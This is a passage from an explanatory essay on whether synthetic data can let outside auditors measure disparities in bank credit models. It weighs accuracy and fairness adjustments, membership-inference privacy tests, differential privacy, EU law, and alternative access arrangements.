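A generator can score well on overall accuracy and still distort a disparity. One based on decision trees scored 935 in the same benchmark, slightly above MOSTLY AI's, but it exaggerated the link between high education and high income among Black women. Sen and colleagues warn that this could obscure a real disparity. They also found that synthetic data tend to be less accurate for groups whose members vary more, even large groups, because their members are spread across many rare combinations of values.

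*Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons why errors can fall unevenly. A small group gives the generator fewer examples to learn from, and the noise added for privacy is often larger relative to the group's numbers. Another group may have patterns too complicated for the generator to represent. The paper proposes training a separate generator for each group, which helps in some settings. In the job-tenure example, this would stop the men's and women's figures from moving closer together, but each generator would have only half the data.

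TabularARGN, the generator that MOSTLY AI later released free of charge, looks better suited to audits than Yuan and Wang's tree. It learns to predict each column from any combination of the others, so it can learn the link between sex and income directly. In *TabularARGN* (2025), Tiwald, Krchova and colleagues, who worked at the company, found it about as accurate as the best alternatives on single columns and pairs of columns. *Privacy-Preserving Tabular Synthetic Data Generation Using TabularARGN* (2025) reports that it ranked similarly in a benchmark that other researchers had built.

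Neither paper's main comparisons measure whether a model's disparity on real data also appears on synthetic data, and there appears to be no published independent test of TabularARGN that does. The software and the Adult data are both public, so anyone could train a random forest and measure its gap between the sexes on real records and again on synthetic ones. Until someone does this on several datasets, an auditor using MOSTLY AI's synthetic data has good reason to ask the bank for the real figures, whether or not she finds a gap.

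### Fair synthetic data

Ebert also helped to develop synthetic data that remove a disparity on purpose. Tiwald, Ebert and Soukup (2021), in *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data*, added a second goal to the training of a generator:

Total loss = accuracy loss + weight × fairness loss

The model is trained to minimize the total loss. The accuracy loss grows when the synthetic data depart from the original, and the fairness loss grows when a chosen outcome differs between groups. Giving the fairness loss more weight makes the groups more equal but the data less faithful to the original.

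In the original Adult data, about 30% of men and 10% of women have high incomes. In the fair version the figures are 25% and 22%, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's rises from 0.33 to 0.88, above the 0.8 required by a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. The researchers also added an artificial column that revealed most people's sex, and the method greatly weakened its link to income. In a similar example by the company, which used COMPAS records, a 24% gap fell to 1%.

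The fair data is meant for training fairer models. A model trained on the fair Adult data gave men and women similar scores when the researchers tested it on real people. Its accuracy fell only from 85.5% to 84.1%, but its F1, a measure of how well a model picks out the high earners, fell from 67.0% to 59.8%.

The same data would invalidate an audit of a model already in use. Suppose a bank's model approves 80% of high earners and 40% of everyone else. With the original incomes, it approves 52% of men and 44% of women, a gap of 8 percentage points. With the fair version, it approves 50% and 48.8%, a gap of about 1 point. The model is the same in both cases, but the generator has given the women higher incomes than real women have. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026), which presents another way to make such data, describes a related danger in training: a model can appear fair while it operates in a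 biased world.

Ebert has warned that synthetic data adjusted for fairness give a wrong picture when people use them for analysis. TabularARGN can generate both ordinary and fairness-adjusted synthetic data, so an auditor who receives a synthetic table should ask the bank for the generator's settings before measuring anything.

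## Whether synthetic data solves the problem of access

Ebert's argument depends on privacy really keeping auditors from data (premise 3) and on synthetic records giving them access without exposing anyone (premise 5). She states the second claim strongly, telling Electronic Specifier that the new dataset contains no real individuals. Disclosure researchers accept that no synthetic row is a real person, but they have shown that a synthetic table as a whole can still reveal who was in the original data.

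### How a membership test works

A membership test checks whether a particular person's record was in the data the generator was trained on. If a bank makes a synthetic table from the records of customers who defaulted, anyone who can work out that a neighbour's record was among them learns that the neighbour defaulted.

To measure this risk, researchers train many copies of a generator, half on data that include a particular person's record and half on data that don't. Each copy produces a synthetic table. The researchers train a classifier to tell which tables came from data with the record, and test it on new tables. If it does no better than guessing, an AUC of 50%, the test has found no leak.

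Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, ran tests like this on Texas hospital records and the Adult census data. Randomly chosen people had almost perfect protection, but people with unusual values mostly had much less. With a table from CTGAN, the test detected one such hospital patient's record nearly as reliably as if the hospital had published the real data. The researchers concluded that synthetic data offer no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than older anonymisation methods, which is the opposite of Ebert's view. They did not test MOSTLY AI's generator.

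### Why distance from real records is a weak safety measure

Membership tests take a lot of computation, so companies often use a check that takes less. The software measures how far the synthetic records are from the nearest real records used in training, then does the same for real records that the generator never used. The dataset passes if the synthetic records are no closer to the training data than the unused real records are. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) lists MOSTLY AI among the companies that use such checks.

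In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) made more than 10,000 synthetic datasets with three older generators, and nearly all of them passed the distance check. Membership tests still worked on many people in the original data. When the researchers tested all 1,000 people in one setup, the AUC was at least 60% for 200 of them and at least 80% for 54. Where some datasets failed the check, the membership tests worked about as well on those that passed as on those that failed.

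The clearest example is a person in the Adult data whose country of origin is "Holland-Netherlands", a value nobody else has. The value appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets when CTGAN trained on that person's record, and in none when it trained without it. Anyone who sees the value in the synthetic data therefore knows that this person was in the original data. The distance check misses the leak because it adds up differences across all the columns, and a synthetic record with that country can differ from the real person's in almost every other column.

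*Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) raises two more objections. The usual score is an average or a low percentile, so it can look fine while one person has hardly any protection. It can also give a false alarm when many real people are alike, because a synthetic record will then be close to some real record without depending on any one person's data.

Publishing privacy scores can leak information. Ganev and De Cristofaro recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers in the training data by repeatedly querying a generator and its privacy scores. An auditor who receives one finished table can't do this, but a bank that gave her the generator and live scores would be taking a serious risk.

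### MOSTLY AI's reply

MOSTLY AI's defence rests on a comparison with held-out records, the removal of rare values and, since November 2024, optional differential privacy.

*Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) describes the comparison, which trains the generator on one of two equally large sets of real records and counts how many synthetic records are closer to that set than to the other. A share near 50% suggests that the generator has learned general patterns. This avoids the false alarms, since similar people appear in both sets, but it scores the whole table, so it could miss the person from the Netherlands. The paper also warns against deleting synthetic records that happen to match real ones, because in a large enough table the gap would show that the real record was there.

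In *Privacy-Preserving Tabular Synthetic Data Generation Using TabularARGN*, the company's engineers concede that distance is a limited measure, and they also run membership tests on two people from the Adult data whose records looked especially exposed. Special treatment of rare values reduced the best attack's accuracy from about 60% to roughly the level of guessing. The software counts a category as rare if fewer than about five to eight people share it, so it would have removed "Holland-Netherlands" before training.

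This is the best evidence for premise 5, but it covers two people in one dataset. Those two were picked because their records were far from their neighbours, a method that Yao and colleagues found overlooks many vulnerable people. The engineers were sensible to try a range of attacks, because Ward and Wang (2025) found in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* that no single attack is the strongest across all generators and datasets. An independent test of every record in several datasets would be much more convincing.

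The TabularARGN paper also gives an example of how much detail an auditor can lose through this protection. One loan dataset had 10,000 rows and almost 5,000 different job titles, about 98% of which appeared fewer than eight times. Merging those rare titles into one category fixed the distance scores but removed nearly every occupation. The engineers leave rigorous measurement of such losses to future work.

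### What differential privacy guarantees and what it costs

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that does not depend on which attack someone tries. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, give the standard definition, which for one person's record amounts to:

P(output | her record is in the data) ≤ e^ε × P(output | another record is in its place)

If an attacker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a woman's record was in the data, a synthetic table made with an epsilon of 1 can raise that estimate to at most 73%. At an epsilon of 0.1 the limit is 52.5%, and at 10 it is 99.995%, which is almost no limit. The guarantee holds whatever people later do with the table, but it doesn't hide facts about groups. If the table shows that seasonal workers often pay late, a lender can hold that against a seasonal worker who was never in the data.

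Differential privacy works by adding noise, and producing a synthetic table takes far more noise than publishing a few totals because the generator has to learn many patterns at once. If a simple generator divided an epsilon of 1 equally among the 105 pairs of columns in a 15-column table, the noise would typically change each count by about 100 people, enough to hide any pattern in a group of fifty. Yuan and Wang's generator reduces the noise by measuring only the strongest links between columns, but it reproduces the weaker links less accurately.

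Angelozzi and Arcolezi report that models trained on differentially private synthetic data can be both less accurate and less fair. Their experiments concern training rather than auditing an existing model, but the distortion has the same source. Stadler and colleagues also found a significant loss of usefulness, and found that two popular programs failed to provide the privacy they guaranteed because they read the list of possible categories directly from the private data. An auditor should therefore ask how the software was tested as well as what epsilon the bank chose.

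*Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026), a study of synthetic text by researchers mostly at Google, is more encouraging. A synthetic phone number can match a real one by chance, so the researchers counted matches with people in the training data and with people the generator had never encountered. On a finance dataset, an ordinary language model produced 492 matches with the first group and 271 with the second, so it was clearly leaking. A differentially private version produced 15 and 11, a difference that could easily be chance. Its epsilon was 10, a setting that formally guarantees very little privacy but may still prevent the leaks that a test can find. The researchers did not run this test on tables of loan applicants.

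### Whether privacy law keeps auditors out

Ebert complains that people wait months for data and that data owners use privacy as an excuse not to share it. She wants policymakers to consider the harm done by not sharing. That is fair, since much of the harm falls on people whom an unexamined model wrongly refuses. But her argument supports access in general, including supervised access to the real records. Zaccour and colleagues, who reject synthetic data for measuring disparities, also say that privacy should not be an excuse for withholding data from auditors.

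The GDPR allows a bank to show personal data to an auditor if the bank has a lawful reason, shares no more than the job requires, and protects what it shares, usually through a contract. The rules are much stricter for special categories of data, which include ethnicity, health and religion but not sex or age. A bank can therefore compare its treatment of men and women more easily than its treatment of ethnic groups.

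The EU's AI Act addresses this difficulty in Article 10(5). Companies that build high-risk systems, a category that includes most credit scoring, may exceptionally use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. They must not share the data with other parties, and they must delete them afterwards.

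This partly supports premise 3. The exception helps a bank's own staff, but it does not let them pass customers' ethnicity to an outside auditor. It also makes synthetic data the first option to consider and real data the fallback. Since published tests show that synthetic data can hide large disparities, a bank would often have good grounds for using real data.

The high-risk rules were due to apply to credit scoring from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and extending the exception from organisations that build AI systems to those that use them as well.

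Synthetic data fall outside the GDPR only if they are anonymous, and being synthetic does not guarantee that. The legal test is whether anyone could identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. In 2014 the EU's data-protection authorities divided this into the risks that someone could single a person out, link records about them, or infer something about them. Their successor body, the European Data Protection Board, said in December 2024 that regulators should judge case by case whether an AI model trained on personal data is anonymous. A bank may therefore have to assess its generator as well as the synthetic data it produces. Ganev and De Cristofaro note that there is no established standard for which privacy scores would satisfy the law.

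How much synthetic data helps with access depends on who the auditor is. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, the authorities that supervise high-risk systems can get full access to training, validation and test data where their work requires it, including by remote connection, so they don't need a synthetic substitute. A hired auditor can see only what her contract allows, so a bank's reluctance to share data may be a bigger obstacle for her than the law.

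Journalists and independent researchers usually have neither legal powers nor a contract. According to Zaccour and colleagues, they often fall back on public data or try to rebuild the model, and they risk legal retaliation from the company. Synthetic data could help them most, because a bank is unlikely to show them its real files. But they would still depend on the bank's goodwill for the synthetic data and for access to the model.

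Ebert has been a member of the Financial Conduct Authority's Synthetic Data Expert Group, which lists model validation among the uses of synthetic data in its 2024 report, *Using Synthetic Data in Financial Services*. The group says that for each purpose, firms have to balance privacy, usefulness and resemblance to the original data. This is much more cautious than telling customers they can share synthetic data without privacy concerns.

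### Four ways to give an auditor access

Ebert's scheme is one of several, and they differ in what the auditor can check and in whom everyone else has to trust.

| Arrangement | What the auditor can check | Who must be trusted | Who is exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company generates synthetic data | How the model responds to plausible cases; group gaps only tentatively | The company, for the records and the generator's settings | Mainly unusual people in the original |
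| The auditor generates synthetic data, then discards the originals | The same, plus the accuracy of the copy while she has the originals | The auditor, to protect and delete the records | Everyone until deletion, then mainly unusual people |
| The auditor works on real data in a secure environment | Real gaps, real outcomes and rare cases | Whoever runs the environment, and the auditor | Everyone, but only to approved people |
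| The company releases protected totals | Agreed measures for agreed groups | The company, to count correctly | Almost nobody, if epsilon is small |

Under Ebert's scheme, the auditor cannot confirm from the synthetic table alone that it is accurate. In the job-tenure example, a real gap of 12 percentage points shrank to 4 in the synthetic data. A bank whose real gap was 4 points could hand over the same table, so the auditor cannot tell which bank she is dealing with unless somebody looks at the original data.

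Letting the auditor run the generator solves that problem but gives up most of the privacy benefit, because she then has everyone's records. While she has them, she can measure the real gap directly. The synthetic table is useful mainly afterwards, for repeating tests or showing other people how the model behaves.

An auditor can learn the most in a secure environment, where she works on the bank's premises or through a controlled connection and someone checks her results before they are released. This arrangement costs more to run, and few journalists will get access. Protected totals are much cheaper and could be public, but the auditor can't use them to explore why a gap exists. Zaccour and colleagues think companies should publish such totals as a minimum, alongside secure access to individual records.

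None of the four guarantees that the company has supplied complete records.

The arrangements also work well together. An auditor can explore a synthetic table, settle on the comparisons that matter, and ask the bank to run them on the real records. *A Framework for Auditable Synthetic Data Generation* (Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) describes an analyst who prepares code on synthetic data before the data holder runs it. According to *AuditLock* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026), researchers using one US Census Bureau survey can develop their programs on synthetic data, then Bureau staff run them on the confidential file and review the output before releasing it. In an audit, though, someone who doesn't work for the bank should run the final check.

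### What independent certification could add

An independent certifier could examine the original data once on behalf of many auditors. She could confirm which records and settings the generator used, run membership tests, and measure how much the synthetic gaps differ from the real ones. Houssiau and colleagues propose a "generator card", a statement of which statistics the generator was allowed to use. The data holder can test the card by running the generator on datasets that share those statistics but differ in other ways. If the output changes, the generator has used information the card doesn't allow.

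Opoku and Banahene add a safeguard against picking a flattering result. The data holder fixes the synthetic files, the analyses and the acceptable error before anyone opens the real test records, and includes a deliberately bad synthetic file that must fail. In their trials, machine-learning generators passed in one of 18 attempts in the first round and none of 12 in the second. These generators ran on default settings with 4,000 training records, and a failure may simply mean that the test had too few real records for a conclusive result.

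That last problem is a large one. Their simplest formula for a sufficient number of real test records is:

n = (8 / m²) × ln(2k / α)

Here k is the number of checks, α is the accepted chance of error, and m is how far inside the acceptable limit the true error lies, for a measure that cannot be off by more than 1. With ten checks and a 5% chance of error, even a perfect synthetic copy would need about 120,000 real records to be reasonably sure of passing at a limit of 2 percentage points, or about 19,000 at a limit of 5 points. Opoku and Banahene give tighter formulas that require fewer records, but a small lender could still struggle to certify its data for a minority group.

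A certificate would cover only the comparisons the certifier had checked, and only for one version of the bank's model. If the bank retrained the model to rely more on job tenure, for example, a link between sex and tenure that the generator had blurred might start to matter, and someone would have to repeat the comparison on real records.
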